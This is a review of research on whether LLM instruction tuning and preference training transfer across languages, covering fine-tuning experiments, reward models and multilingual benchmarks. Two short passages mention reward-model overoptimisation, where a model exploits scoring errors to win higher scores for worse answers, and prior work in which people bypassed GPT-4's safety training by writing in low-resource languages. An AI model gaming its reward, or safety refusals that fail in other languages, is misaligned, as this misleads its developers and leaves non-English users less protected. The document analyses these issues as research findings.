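Transfer was much weaker when Chirkova and Nikoulina used a learning rate that was too low or too high. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and they tried three values for every model. At $10^{-6}$, the models learned too little, and in some languages their replies were less often relevant. At $10^{-4}$, they overfitted to English and mixed it into their replies in other languages. At $10^{-5}$, models trained on all of Dolly did well in all four languages.

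The researchers chose the learning rate by checking the language, spelling and relevance of the replies in every language. So French replies influenced which version of the model they kept, even though no French examples were used in training. A developer who never looks at French output might well choose a worse version.

The second row of the table shows results for LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully chosen English examples. Training on LIMA instead of Dolly lowered helpfulness by about a tenth in English and by almost a third in the other languages. A smaller sample of Dolly gave similar results, which suggests that the cause was the amount of data and not its content.

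The number of training steps stayed the same, though, so a model trained on 1,000 Dolly examples would have seen each one about 15 times as often as a model trained on all 15,000. This repetition may be what tied the model to English, in which case stopping earlier might have helped. Chirkova and Nikoulina don't report testing this.

The LIMA model's scores also suggest that model judges can overrate answers. GPT-3.5 rated its helpfulness outside English at 1.52, while people rated it at 0.94. The researchers attribute the difference to the length of its answers, since GPT-3.5 tends to favour long ones.

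### How many languages the training data needs

Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023), in *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, came to a different conclusion about English-only training. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 3,200 conversations, all in English at first. They then replaced 200 with Spanish conversations, another 200 with Russian, and so on through German, Chinese and French. The six-language set was still 69% English.

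They translated 300 requests into each test language and had GPT-3.5 grade the replies from 1 to 6. The published charts don't give exact values, but they show that in languages with a moderate or large amount of pretraining text, grades rose sharply once the fine-tuning data included Spanish as well as English, then levelled off at three languages. Adding the test language itself usually made no significant difference.

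Output-language agreement also improved. After training on the full collection of conversations, which covers more than 30 languages, Llama 2 almost always answered German, Bulgarian and Icelandic prompts in the same language. Agreement was lower after English-only training.

Much of the rise in the grades probably comes from this improvement in language. Kew and colleagues gave every reply in the wrong language the lowest grade, 1. If a share $a$ of the replies is in the right language and those replies have an average grade $h$, the overall average is

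$$\bar g = a\,h+(1-a)\cdot 1$$

With $h=4$, raising $a$ from 50% to 100% lifts the average from 2.5 to 4, although no answer improves. The rule is reasonable, since a Bulgarian user may have no use for an English reply. But because of it, we can't tell from the grades whether adding Spanish made the answers more helpful or just put them in the right language.

The rule also helps explain why some tasks gained more than others. In sentence simplification, the researchers multiplied the score by output-language agreement, and the gains were again large when the whole prompt was in the test language. Gains were small for finding a phrase in a passage. A model that always replies in English would lose nothing on the other two tests. Multiple-choice questions required only a letter from A to E, which is the same in German as in English, and showed no consistent gain. On XNLI, the researchers compared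 the probabilities of fixed texts, and the scores hardly changed.

Two further experiments tested what the extra languages contributed. The Spanish and Russian conversations might have helped by introducing new kinds of request, so the researchers replaced them with translations of the original English conversations and got about the same results. They also varied the number of languages while keeping the number of non-English examples at 400, and found that adding languages helped more than adding examples in the same language.

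InstructGPT's supervised examples probably included between 100 and 500 in languages other than English. Just 200 Spanish conversations made a large difference to Llama 2, so those examples could have been enough to get GPT-3 to answer in French before any preference training. Kew and colleagues report that French made up 1.02% of GPT-3's pretraining documents and Swedish 0.06%, which may be part of the reason InstructGPT answered its Swedish prompt in English.

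### Are two languages really necessary?

Kew and colleagues write that fine-tuning on two or three languages is "necessary and sufficient" for instruction following to carry over to other languages, though even six weren't sufficient for languages with very little pretraining text. A program could identify the language of Llama 2's replies in Greek, Hindi and Icelandic, but the replies were mostly nonsense. The 70-billion-parameter version did better in these languages, though still poorly.

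Multilingual fine-tuning is not always necessary for good responses in languages other than English. Chirkova and Nikoulina got good French, Portuguese and Russian after English-only training of models from the same family that Kew and colleagues used. Kew and colleagues also tried another base model, Falcon 7B, which did well in French without any French in fine-tuning but failed in most other languages.

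The training methods could explain the disagreement. Kew and colleagues ran 2,000 updates on batches of 64 sequences. If each sequence held one conversation, the model went through its 3,200 conversations about 40 times. Heavy repetition of a small English data set is also a plausible reason for LIMA's failure. Kew and colleagues report only one learning rate, while Chirkova and Nikoulina chose the best of three. Running both methods on the same data would show whether they explain the disagreement.

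Until then, it is reasonable to conclude that English-only SFT can work but is fragile. Adding a few hundred examples in a second and third language is an easy safeguard and didn't hurt English performance.

### How often models reply in the wrong language

A program can check the language of a reply much more reliably than its helpfulness. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, built a test around this, with 7,100 prompts covering 15 languages. "Language confusion" is their term for a reply that is wholly or partly in the wrong language. Their main measure is strict:

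$$\text{line-level pass rate}=\frac{\text{replies with every line in the right language}}{\text{all replies}}$$

In one part of the test, the prompt is in the same language the user wants for the reply. In the other, an English prompt asks for a reply in another language. These are the average pass rates of some tuned models.

| Model | Prompt in the user's language | English prompt that names another language |
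|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 48.3% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0% | 81.4% |
| Mistral Large | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| Command R+ | 99.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 92.4% |

An average across languages can hide total failure in one of them. Llama 2 stayed in the user's language 95.7% of the time in Spanish, 59.0% in German and 0% in Korean. Its base version did so far more often, averaging 97.5%, but a model can stay in the right language without answering the question. GPT-3, for example, stayed in Swedish but wrote more exercises instead of a story.

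Llama's tuning included more than SFT, so we can't tell from this comparison which stage was responsible. To isolate SFT, Marchisio and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Command R, a model from their company, Cohere. They used English examples in one run and a 90% English mixture in another. The pass rates below are for prompts in the user's language.

| Version of Command R | Average | Arabic | French | Italian |
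|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, bare request | 86.2% | 94.9% | 85.3% | 74.0% |
| Base, five worked examples | 99.0% | 99.6% | 98.3% | 100% |
| English SFT | 77.8% | 54.1% | 86.9% | 96.0% |
| SFT with 10% other languages | 98.3% | 99.7% | 98.7% | 99.0% |

English SFT made the model much more likely to switch out of Arabic, hardly changed its French and improved its Italian. Making a tenth of the training mixture non-English almost eliminated the switching, in line with what Kew and colleagues found.

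Prompting the base model with five worked examples in languages other than the one being tested did as well without changing any weights. English SFT therefore left the model worse at replying in the right language than a well-prompted base model. The comparison covers only the language of the reply, so the tuned model may still have given more useful answers.

The extra languages didn't help when an English prompt asked for a reply in another language. The pass rate was 78.3% after English SFT and 78.2% with the mixture. Marchisio and colleagues suggest that this task depends mostly on following an English instruction such as "Reply in French", which English examples already teach.

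Sampling temperature also affects how often stray English words appear in replies. They tended to appear where the model had several plausible next words, so anything that gives less likely words a better chance increases the risk. In six languages with non-Latin scripts, 97.2% of Command R's otherwise correct replies were free of stray English words at temperature 0, compared with 86.5% at temperature 1, the setting OpenAI used for InstructGPT. But whole lines in the wrong language hardly became more common, so temperature alone is unlikely to explain a Swedish request that gets an entire story in English.

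Llama's pass rate rose from 46% to 99% between versions 3 and 3.1, so developers can largely prevent replies in the wrong language when the request is in a widely used one. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same test on smaller Llama models. Llama 3 8B, which had no multilingual instruction tuning, often switched to another language, usually English. It is also a 2024 model, so its failures are weak evidence about models released in 2025 and 2026. The 15 languages in the test all have a good deal of text online, so a high pass rate doesn't show that a model will answer a Yoruba request in Yoruba.

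## Preference-training experiments across languages

In English, preference training usually adds something beyond supervised fine-tuning (SFT), as Kirk and colleagues found when they compared SFT with RLHF. It may add little in French if SFT on English examples already gets a model to answer French requests. But the improvement from English preference training could carry over to French in two ways. Training on English prompts changes weights that the model also uses for French. A reward model trained on English comparisons may also be able to score French answers, which would let a developer train on French prompts without having French speakers compare answers.

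### Translated feedback in 26 languages

An early project, *Okapi* (Lai, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), produced feedback for each of 26 languages. The researchers had ChatGPT translate 158,000 English instructions and their answers into these languages, then fine-tuned BLOOM and LLaMA models on the translations. The tuned models generated several answers to each instruction. ChatGPT translated these answers into English and ranked them for correctness, coherence and naturalness. Lai and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on these rankings generally worked better than supervised fine-tuning alone.

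Translation can hide bad grammar and replies in the wrong language, so ChatGPT may miss these problems if it ranks replies only by their translations. Letting OpenAI's labellers use a translation service has the same weakness.

Dang and colleagues note that multilingual models without preference training later outperformed the Okapi models. They suspected that translated data were the cause, since translations often contain stilted phrasing known as translationese. Okapi also had a separate model for each language, so it couldn't show whether feedback in one language helps in another.

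### Aya 23 with feedback in one, five or 23 languages

Dang and colleagues machine-translated about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, into the 22 other languages that Aya 23 8B supports. Two Cohere models answered each prompt. Command R+ answered in the prompt's language, while Command answered in English and its answers were machine-translated. A reward model rather than a person then picked the better answer. It ranked the translated answer lower 91% of the time, so training on the non-English data mostly teaches a model to prefer text written directly in a language to translated text.

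The researchers trained Aya on four mixtures of these data:

- 50,000 prompts in English;
- 10,000 prompts in each of five languages (English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese);
- about 2,200 prompts in each of the 23 languages;
- 10,000 prompts in each of the 23 languages, or 230,000 in total.

They used each mixture once with DPO, which learns from the stored pairs of answers, and once with RLOO, which needs only the prompts.

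GPT-4-Turbo compared each trained model's responses with those of the original Aya 23 on 200 translated instructions per language, and could call a tie. The table gives averages over the languages missing from the preference data, of which there were 22 after English-only training and 18 after training in five languages.

| Preference data | Method | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
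| English | DPO | 42.9% | 40.9% | 16.2% | 2.0 |
| English | RLOO | 46.3% | 39.3% | 14.4% | 7.0 |
| Five languages | DPO | 43.3% | 39.5% | 17.2% | 3.8 |
| Five languages | RLOO | 54.9% | 35.5% | 9.6% | 19.4 |

Three of the four win rates are below 50%, but all four models did better than the original on average. A win rate below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that a model got worse, because the judge can declare ties. In 1,000 comparisons, the RLOO model in the second row would win 463, lose 393 and tie 144, so it wins 54.1% of the time if we leave out the ties.

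Dang and colleagues give the margin in the second row as 7.3 points, although subtracting 39.3 from 46.3 gives 7.0. That is too big a difference to come from rounding. They also report that this model lost 38.9% of comparisons across all 23 languages and 38.5% in English, which makes it possible to work out the loss rate for the other 22:

$$\frac{23\times 38.9-38.5}{22}\approx 38.9$$

The same calculation reproduces both figures in the first row, so the 39.3 is probably a misprint and the true margin is 7.3 or 7.4 points.

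### Does English feedback help on its own?

The test of each English-only model included 4,400 comparisons outside English (200 instructions in each of 22 languages), so the difference between wins and losses has a 95% margin of error of about 2.7 points. DPO's gain of 2.0 points could therefore be due to chance, but RLOO's gain of about 7 is unlikely to be. The real uncertainty is larger because every language had the same 200 instructions, so the results for different languages aren't independent.

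The two methods also differed in how well their gains carried over from English to other languages. After English-only training, DPO's margin was 18.5 points in English and 2.0 in the other languages, while RLOO's was 9.0 in English and about 7 elsewhere. Each English figure is based on only 200 comparisons, but a direct comparison of the two models showed the same pattern. GPT-4-Turbo chose the DPO model's responses more often in English, by 46.5% to 37.5%, and the RLOO model's more often on average across all 23 languages, by 44.2% to 40.3%.

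Dang and colleagues suggest that RLOO carries over better because it trains the model on new answers the model generates itself. This would fit the advantage Kirk and colleagues found for RLHF over SFT on some unfamiliar English requests, though they did not compare RLHF with DPO.

Adding four more languages raised RLOO's margin on unseen languages from about 7 points to 19.4, even though the total number of prompts stayed the same. Its margin on the five training languages was about 16 points, calculated from the published averages, so the unseen languages gained at least as much. This may be because updates that help in all five languages build up during training while updates that only suit English don't, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

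RLOO did no better on the instructions when the same number of prompts was spread over all 23 languages instead of five. Its average margin across the 23 languages was 18.6 points with five training languages and 16.0 with 23. In a second test, on news summaries in 15 languages, RLOO's margin rose with the number of training languages, from 22.2 points with English only to 34.9 with five languages and 45.4 with all 23.

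### Unseen only in the last stage

The experiment's main limit is that the languages were unseen only in preference training, since Aya 23's pretraining and SFT had covered all 23 languages. Testing OpenAI's claim about French would mean starting from a base model, giving it SFT and then preference training in English only, and measuring its French after each stage.

The experiment also involved little direct human feedback. A reward model ranked the training answers, and GPT-4-Turbo judged the results. The two agreed on about 87% of answer pairs, so RLOO trained the model toward preferences similar to those used to evaluate it. Both judges presumably learned their preferences partly from people, but nobody checked whether French speakers liked the new answers better.

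Dang and colleagues publish separate results for each language only for the models trained on 230,000 prompts. For RLOO, the margins range from 7 points in French to 36 in Hindi. DPO had a margin of −10.5 points in Spanish, even though its training data included 10,000 Spanish prompts. With 200 comparisons, the margin of error is about 13 points, so the model may not have become worse in Spanish. Without separate results for each language for the English-only models, readers can't tell whether an average gain includes losses in some languages.

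Preference training did little damage to other abilities. On multiple-choice exam questions in 15 languages, Aya scored 48.2% before preference training, 48.5% after DPO and 48.0% after RLOO. On school mathematics in seven languages, its score fell from 36.6% to 36.1% after DPO and to 35.1% after RLOO. These losses are much smaller than those plain PPO caused in GPT-3, although RLOO lowered the Spanish mathematics score from 45.2% to 38.4%.

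### A run that got worse

In the RLOO run on 230,000 prompts, the model's quality dropped sharply after half a pass through the data. In every other run, the model was at its best at the end of training, after two passes. The researchers report results for the best version they saved, so the win rates don't show the decline.

Dang and colleagues think the cause may be overoptimisation of the reward model, in which a model learns to exploit scoring mistakes and gets higher scores for worse answers. This run covered all 23 languages with many prompts in each, which they say may have given the model more chances to find such mistakes. They also cite earlier work in which people got around GPT-4's safety training by writing in low-resource languages, and suspect that reward models have similar weaknesses.

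The number of languages may not have caused the deterioration, however. Half a pass through 230,000 prompts is 115,000 prompts, while the other RLOO runs stopped at 100,000, after two passes through 50,000. They might also have deteriorated if training had continued. Training for longer on the smaller 23-language mixture would help to settle this, as would plotting the reward against the judge's verdicts for each language.

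### Reward models that score a language they weren't trained on

During PPO, a reward model whose training data included very few French comparisons scored InstructGPT's answers to French prompts. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) tested how well such scores work by training a reward model on people's judgements in one language and using it to improve a model that writes in another.

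The summarisation experiments used human ratings in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, with between about 7,700 and 14,000 per language. The dialogue experiments used human comparisons of chat replies in English, Spanish and Russian. The models that wrote the answers had already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in the target language. The reward model then guided either PPO or best-of-64, in which the fine-tuned model writes 64 answers and the reward model picks one.

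Native or advanced speakers made 250 comparisons between the new summaries and those of the SFT model for each combination of languages. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement. These are the results for PPO.

| Language of the reward model | English summaries | Spanish summaries |
|---|---|---|
| German | 64.4% | 64.2% |
| English | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| Spanish | 58.7% | 62.7% |
| Russian | 61.9% | 60.6% |
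| Turkish | 63.3% | 64.9% |
| Vietnamese | 66.2% | 64.7% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about six points. Every reward model therefore led to better summaries, whatever language its ratings were in, but the ranking of the reward models could be due to chance. These results are stronger evidence about human feedback than those of the Aya experiment, because people provided both the training ratings and the final judgments.

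The results are weaker for dialogue, which is closer to what InstructGPT does. PPO didn't work well on these data, so the researchers relied on best-of-64. Spanish replies won 52.0% of the human comparisons with an English reward model and 56.4% with a Spanish one. Each figure comes from only 100 comparisons, so the margin of error is about ten points and neither result is clearly an improvement. When language models judged the Spanish replies chosen with the English reward model, the win rate was higher, at 65.0% with Google's PaLM 2 and 58.0% with GPT-4.

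The study's highest human win rate, 71.4%, came from using a Spanish reward model on English replies. A developer with English feedback needs to use an English reward model on replies in other languages, and the human evidence for doing that is good for summaries but inconclusive for chat.

Wu and colleagues also tried replacing SFT data in the target language with examples machine-translated from another language. With best-of-64, the summaries became much worse, partly because the translated examples came from different kinds of text, such as how-to articles instead of news. The decline was usually smaller with PPO. All six languages have plenty of text online, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen in Yoruba, where the reward model might handle the language too poorly to score answers reliably.

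### Why another language's reward model sometimes did better

Wu and colleagues found that a German reward model often wasn't the best guide for German summaries. The table shows win rates for best-of-64 as judged by PaLM 2. Using a model as the judge allowed many more comparisons than people could make.

| Language of the summaries | Reward model in the same language | English reward model |
|---|---|---|
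| German | 52.3% | 56.4% |
| Spanish | 62.4% | 66.1% |
| Russian | 63.6% | 70.7% |
| Turkish | 60.4% | 67.2% |
| Vietnamese | 58.0% | 63.1% |

The English reward model did better in all five languages, and the result was the same with GPT-4 as the judge. The simplest explanation is that it was trained on more ratings, about 14,000 compared with fewer than 9,000 in any other language.

But this can't explain the results for Russian summaries, where all five reward models for other languages beat the Russian one. The Turkish and Vietnamese reward models learned from almost the same number of ratings as the Russian one and reached win rates of 66.6% and 65.6%.

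Wu and colleagues propose that a reward model picks up accidental patterns in the language it was trained on. For example, the Russian summaries that people rated highly might happen to contain a stock phrase. The Russian reward model would learn to score that phrase highly, and best-of-64 would then select summaries that contain it, whether or not they are good. A Turkish reward model would not have learned to favor it, so its scores would depend more on features that good summaries share in any language.

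They offer two pieces of evidence. In one test, they tried to predict each reward model's scores from the words in a text, ignoring their order. The words explained 65% of the variation in scores when the reward model and the text were in the same language, and 63% when they were in different languages. That fits the explanation, but the difference is tiny.

In the other test, the researchers translated the ratings data into the target language and trained a new reward model on the translation. The average win rate was 57.5%, compared with 58.8% for the reward model trained on the untranslated data, which suggests that familiarity with the language isn't all that matters. Translation errors could also explain the result, as the researchers acknowledge.

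Language similarity didn't predict how well feedback carried over. In the human comparisons, the Vietnamese reward model had the highest score for English summaries after PPO, though the two languages are unrelated. Developers therefore can't choose a source language by similarity alone, but English was usually a good choice in these experiments.

### English feedback on a model's own answers

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, used English feedback to improve two newer models that had already been instruction-tuned, EuroLLM-9B and a 3-billion-parameter version of Aya. They translated 20,000 instructions into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and had the models write 64 answers to each instruction in each language. A reward model then scored the answers. It was built on a multilingual base model but trained only on English comparisons.

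From each set of 64, the highest-scoring answer became the preferred one for DPO. The rejected answer was the one with a score closest to

$$\mu-2\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the average score of the set and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If the scores follow a bell curve, only one or two of the 64 answers score lower than this. The method needs the reward model to rank answers correctly within a language, but it doesn't matter if French answers get higher scores than Danish ones overall.

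On 498 open-ended prompts per language, a Qwen model acting as judge preferred the trained EuroLLM to the original in all seven languages, including English. Win rates ranged from 53.8% in Danish to 58.4% in Dutch. A second judge, Magistral, also preferred the trained model in all seven, but by smaller margins. For the small Aya model, the Qwen judge gave win rates of 55.5% to 66.3%, while Magistral gave 47.4% to 54.9%. The reward model was also built on a Qwen model, so it may share some of the Qwen judge's preferences. Zhang and colleagues did no human evaluation.

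They also tested EuroLLM on reading, knowledge and grammar in three languages that this training did not include. After DPO, its scores rose by 0.5 points in Norwegian, 0.4 in Portuguese and 0.2 in Swedish. After SFT on translated answers, they fell by 5.7, 8.2 and 5.2 points. English feedback therefore did not lower scores in these languages, but gains this small are hardly evidence of transfer. The tests also do not measure how well a model follows open-ended instructions.

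The small Aya model's scores on these tests barely changed in the languages it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues write that it improved in 11 of 14 settings, but their results table shows improvements in only seven, none larger than 0.6 points.

In one comparison, the researchers tested whether the prompts need translating. They trained EuroLLM with DPO either on English data only or on data in the test language, and measured the change in its scores in points.

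| Training data | Danish | German | Spanish | French | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | +1.8 | +0.9 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Language of the test | +1.0 | +1.0 | −1.3 | +0.6 | +3.6 | +0.2 |

Preference data translated into the test language did better than English data in four of the six languages, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that translation is worthwhile. But nearly all of the advantage comes from Italian, which had only three tests. In the other five languages, English data gave an average gain of 0.6 points and translated data 0.3. English-only preference training was about as good as training in the test language here, mostly because neither changed the scores much.

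The results of *CROCO* and the Aya 23 experiment seem to conflict on whether a model should write new answers during training. In the Aya 23 experiment, Dang and colleagues found that RLOO, which does this, clearly beat DPO. In *CROCO*, Zhang and colleagues found that a version of DPO with new answers did slightly worse than ordinary DPO, but they tested it only in Danish, with 16 answers per prompt instead of 64.

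The source of the stored answers may explain the difference. In the Aya 23 experiment, DPO used answers written by other models, while in *CROCO* the model learned from its own. When Zhang and colleagues instead trained EuroLLM on answers from the small Aya model, much of the benefit disappeared. Both studies therefore suggest that preference training works better across languages when a model learns from its own answers.

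### Does training against harm carry over?

Most of these tests reward helpful, well-written answers, so they provide little evidence about harm. In *Preference Tuning for Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li and colleagues (2024) studied one kind of harm, toxic language, and concluded that preference tuning to reduce it carries over to other languages.

Even if a model writes less toxic text in a new language, it may still comply with harmful requests in that language. Avoiding toxic text requires making some words and phrases less likely, but to refuse a request for help with a crime, the model has to recognise what the user is asking for. Earlier work on GPT-4 that Dang and colleagues cite suggests that refusals carry over poorly to low-resource languages.

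### Rewards from a program instead of people

*GRPO Beyond English* (2026) is the largest study of reinforcement learning across languages so far. Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues trained models on logic and mathematics puzzles, and a program checked whether each final answer was correct. The study shows in unusual detail how reinforcement learning in one language affects others, but it can't show whether people's preferences carry over, because it used no human feedback.

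The researchers trained 12 copies of each of nine models with up to 8 billion parameters: one in each of 11 languages and one on all 11 together. They used GRPO, the method from the IFBench experiments that scores several answers to the same prompt against one another. A correct answer earned an extra reward if the model had reasoned in English. The table shows the average gain across the nine models, in percentage points, on kinds of puzzle that were not in the training data. None of the models trained on Korean puzzles.

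| Training language | English | French | Russian | Swahili | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9.1 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| French | 7.9 | 8.7 | 8.6 | 5.6 | 9.3 |
| Russian | 8.7 | 9.4 | 11.3 | 5.9 | 10.0 |
| Thai | 8.6 | 9.4 | 10.5 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Swahili | 6.0 | 7.5 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| All 11 | 8.3 | 8.5 | 9.8 | 6.2 | 9.7 |

Training in English, Russian or Thai improved the French results at least as much as training in French did. The Swahili results, however, improved most with training in Swahili, which helped the other languages least.

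The gap was wider on the kinds of puzzle the models had practised. On those puzzles, training in Swahili raised Swahili scores by 32.2 points, while training in Telugu, the next best language, raised them by 20.5. By contrast, training in French raised French scores by 25.6 points, and training in Spanish came within one point of that gain.

Reasoning in English probably helped the gains carry over. A model trained on French puzzles was given the questions in French but reasoned mostly in English, so much of its training was the same whatever the language of the puzzles. Each combination of model and language had only one training run, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

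In other runs, Dobler and colleagues rewarded the models for reasoning in the language of the puzzle. Models trained in a single language only partly learned to do this. Given puzzles in a new language, they reasoned in that language 35% of the time and in their training language 51% of the time. Models trained on all 11 languages consistently reasoned in the puzzle's language, even when they had not trained on it.

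If all the training prompts are in French, a model earns the same reward whether it learns to reason in French or in the user's language. Only examples in other languages can separate the two. Something similar could explain why InstructGPT answered a Swedish request in English, since nearly all of its feedback rewarded English answers to English prompts.

Training in one language also sometimes seriously harmed performance in others. Instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 became far worse at some puzzles with English content after training in Swahili or Telugu, although they kept their ability in the training language. On hard mathematics problems, the 4-billion-parameter version lost an average of 15.7 points in the language it was trained on and 20.7 points in the others. Including English prompts reduced the damage, and training only on English mostly prevented it.

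Dobler and colleagues left out the KL penalty, which RLHF uses to keep a model close to its starting point, and they acknowledge that including it might have limited these losses. The same models held steady or improved slightly on easy mathematics problems, so a developer who tested only on those would have missed the losses.

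## Benchmarks of released models, and the errors in them

Training experiments can show what causes transfer, but most use small models. Researchers test widely used models by giving them the same requests in several languages, such as Hindi or Amharic, and comparing the scores. These benchmarks are useful for finding languages in which a model follows instructions badly, but much less useful for studying transfer, because developers rarely disclose their training data and errors in the tests can create or hide a gap between languages.

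### Instructions that a program can check

Many multilingual benchmarks extend IFEval, an English test in which a program checks each answer. A prompt might require at least 300 words, three paragraphs, a certain keyword or an answer in the JSON data format. Checking costs almost nothing, and the program isn't biased toward long or fluent answers.

Translation can change what these instructions require. One IFEval prompt asks for a funny haiku about moms that contains the keywords "mom" and "mother". In *IndicIFEval*, Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues (2026) used software to translate the prompt into Hindi, which turned both keywords into the same word, *maa*. A model that uses that word once therefore meets both requirements. Another prompt asks for a German translation of a Chinese sentence about today's weather, without the German word *heute* (today). The software translated both the Chinese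 sentence and the forbidden word into Hindi. Almost any answer would now pass, because a German sentence is unlikely to contain the Hindi word for "today".

Other translations make the test harder. For example, an English prompt can ask for an answer in capital letters without specifying that the answer be in English. When that prompt is translated into Hindi, a model that sensibly replies in Hindi will fail, because Hindi script has no capitals. Jayakumar and colleagues cite Marco-Bench-MIF, an earlier benchmark in 30 languages, in which machine-translated prompts underestimated accuracy by 7–22% compared with prompts adapted to each language. On balance, careless translation makes instruction following seem to carry over less well than it does.

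### Fourteen Indic languages

IndicIFEval, released in February 2026, has about 800 prompts in each of 14 languages, all checked by a native speaker. For the part adapted from IFEval, the researchers kept 490 of the original 541 prompts. They replaced some American references with Indian ones, added "Respond in English" to prompts about capital letters, and translated keywords separately so that the prompt and the checking program would use the same word. The native speakers then rejected up to 50 translations per language and corrected up to 61 of the 200 keywords, with the most corrections in Sanskrit.

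Jayakumar and colleagues compared other languages with English using the 321 prompts that had a correct translation in every language. An answer counts as a success only if it meets all the constraints in its prompt.

| Model | English | Average of 14 languages | Hindi | Odia | Sanskrit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | 90.0% | 91.0% | 86.0% | 86.3% |
| GPT-5 | 95.0% | 88.9% | 92.8% | 89.1% | 80.4% |
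| Gemma 3 27B | 88.2% | 76.1% | 85.0% | 69.2% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.6% | 72.0% | 79.4% | 63.5% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 88.2% | 62.7% | 74.1% | 52.6% | 54.5% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 77.3% | 38.8% | 70.4% | 35.5% | 29.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.6% | 38.2% | 53.6% | 28.0% | 32.4% |

On average, the best models score only five or six percentage points lower in the other languages than in English, and GPT-5's loss in Hindi is seven prompts out of 321, which could be chance. Smaller open models lose far more. English scores don't reliably predict scores in the other languages, since Llama 3.1 8B beats Aya Expanse 32B in English but trails it by 17 points in Hindi. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025, so newer models may have smaller gaps.

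Models followed instructions about formats such as bullet points well but had more trouble with keywords. They were much better at leaving a word out than at putting one in. Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that the models understand the concepts but struggle to produce the exact word. Part of the difference has a simpler explanation, since most answers leave out any given word by chance, even if the model never understood the instruction.

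Some prompts are written in an Indic language but ask for an answer in English. On the Hindi versions of these prompts, models scored an average of 28 points lower than on the English versions, compared with 11 to 16 points lower for other kinds of constraint. Some models answered in the language of the prompt, and others answered in English but ignored the instruction about capital letters. These models write good English, so they must have trouble understanding the Hindi instruction or acting on it.

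The checking program can also wrongly fail answers to English prompts. When an English prompt asked for a reply in another language, the Gemma models often added a translation in brackets, and the program failed those answers for containing the wrong language. An error like this lowers the English score and makes the gap between English and other languages look smaller, which exaggerates how well instruction following carries over.

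Qwen3 models can either reason at length before answering or answer immediately, and Jayakumar and colleagues tested each one both ways. Reasoning raised scores by about 5 to 8 points and narrowed the gap to English at every size except the smallest, where it hardly helped. A benchmark run without reasoning may therefore overstate the gap that users of the same model would see.

The other part of IndicIFEval starts from text that people wrote in each language. The researchers found passages that already met a constraint, such as containing a word exactly twice, and had Gemini 2.5 write a request that the passage would answer. These prompts are more natural than translated ones, but they have no English version and differ between languages, so the scores can't be compared across languages.

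The ranking of models also changed. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64.1% on these prompts and Gemini 3 Pro 62.6%, although Gemini had led by more than 50 points on the translated ones. Jayakumar and colleagues don't explain why. This part of the benchmark covers only six kinds of constraint, including how often a keyword appears, and a model that writes longer answers might use the keyword too many times. Whatever the cause, a score for "instruction following in Hindi" depends heavily on which instructions the test includes.

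### Twenty-three languages in 2025

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) had already tested a wider range of languages in *MAXIFE*. They combined 795 everyday requests with 47 kinds of instruction and translated them into 22 languages, and native speakers reviewed the translations. A program checked most answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded qualities such as style and tone. Answers could earn partial credit.

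| Model | English | Swedish | Low-resource languages | Quechua |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.2% | 89.6% | 71.2% | 39.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.9% | 87.6% | 73.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.6% | 69.4% | 31.5% | 29.5% |

These models are now mainly of historical interest. All three did about as well in Swedish as in English, or better, a few years after InstructGPT had answered its Swedish prompt in English. GPT-4o did much worse than Claude in Quechua, an indigenous language family of the Andes, although the two were almost level in English. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also graded some of the answers and may have favoured its own, but that preference would have helped it in English too.

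Liu and colleagues then gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the requests in English and asked for replies in the other languages. The average score rose from 31.5% to 52.7% in low-resource languages but barely changed in high-resource ones. So a large part of the failure in languages like Kyrgyz came from not understanding the request, since the model could often produce an acceptable reply when the request was in English. These scores may somewhat overstate the gain, because a reply in English would still pass a check on its length or format.

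### Tasks on websites

A longer task gives a model more chances to make mistakes. For *LOWAGENT* (October 2026), Monjur, Nisar and colleagues built six working websites, including a shop, a railway booking system and a government portal. Each exists in English, Bengali, Hindi, Urdu and Amharic, which is spoken in Ethiopia. The model reads a text version of a page and chooses one action at a time, such as following a link or filling in a form. At the end, a program checks the model's answer or the state of the website's database.

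There are 450 text tasks in each language. The table gives the success rate in English and the change from it in percentage points.

| Model | English | Bengali | Hindi | Urdu | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.4% | −3.7 | −1.5 | −4.0 | −7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.3% | −7.3 | −6.6 | −9.3 | −16.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.6% | −11.2 | −8.9 | −15.6 | −14.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 64.2% | −14.4 | −10.4 | −15.1 | −33.3 |
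| Gemma 3 27B | 52.9% | −9.8 | −12.2 | −11.1 | −18.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9% | −16.0 | −11.6 | −12.7 | −34.5 |
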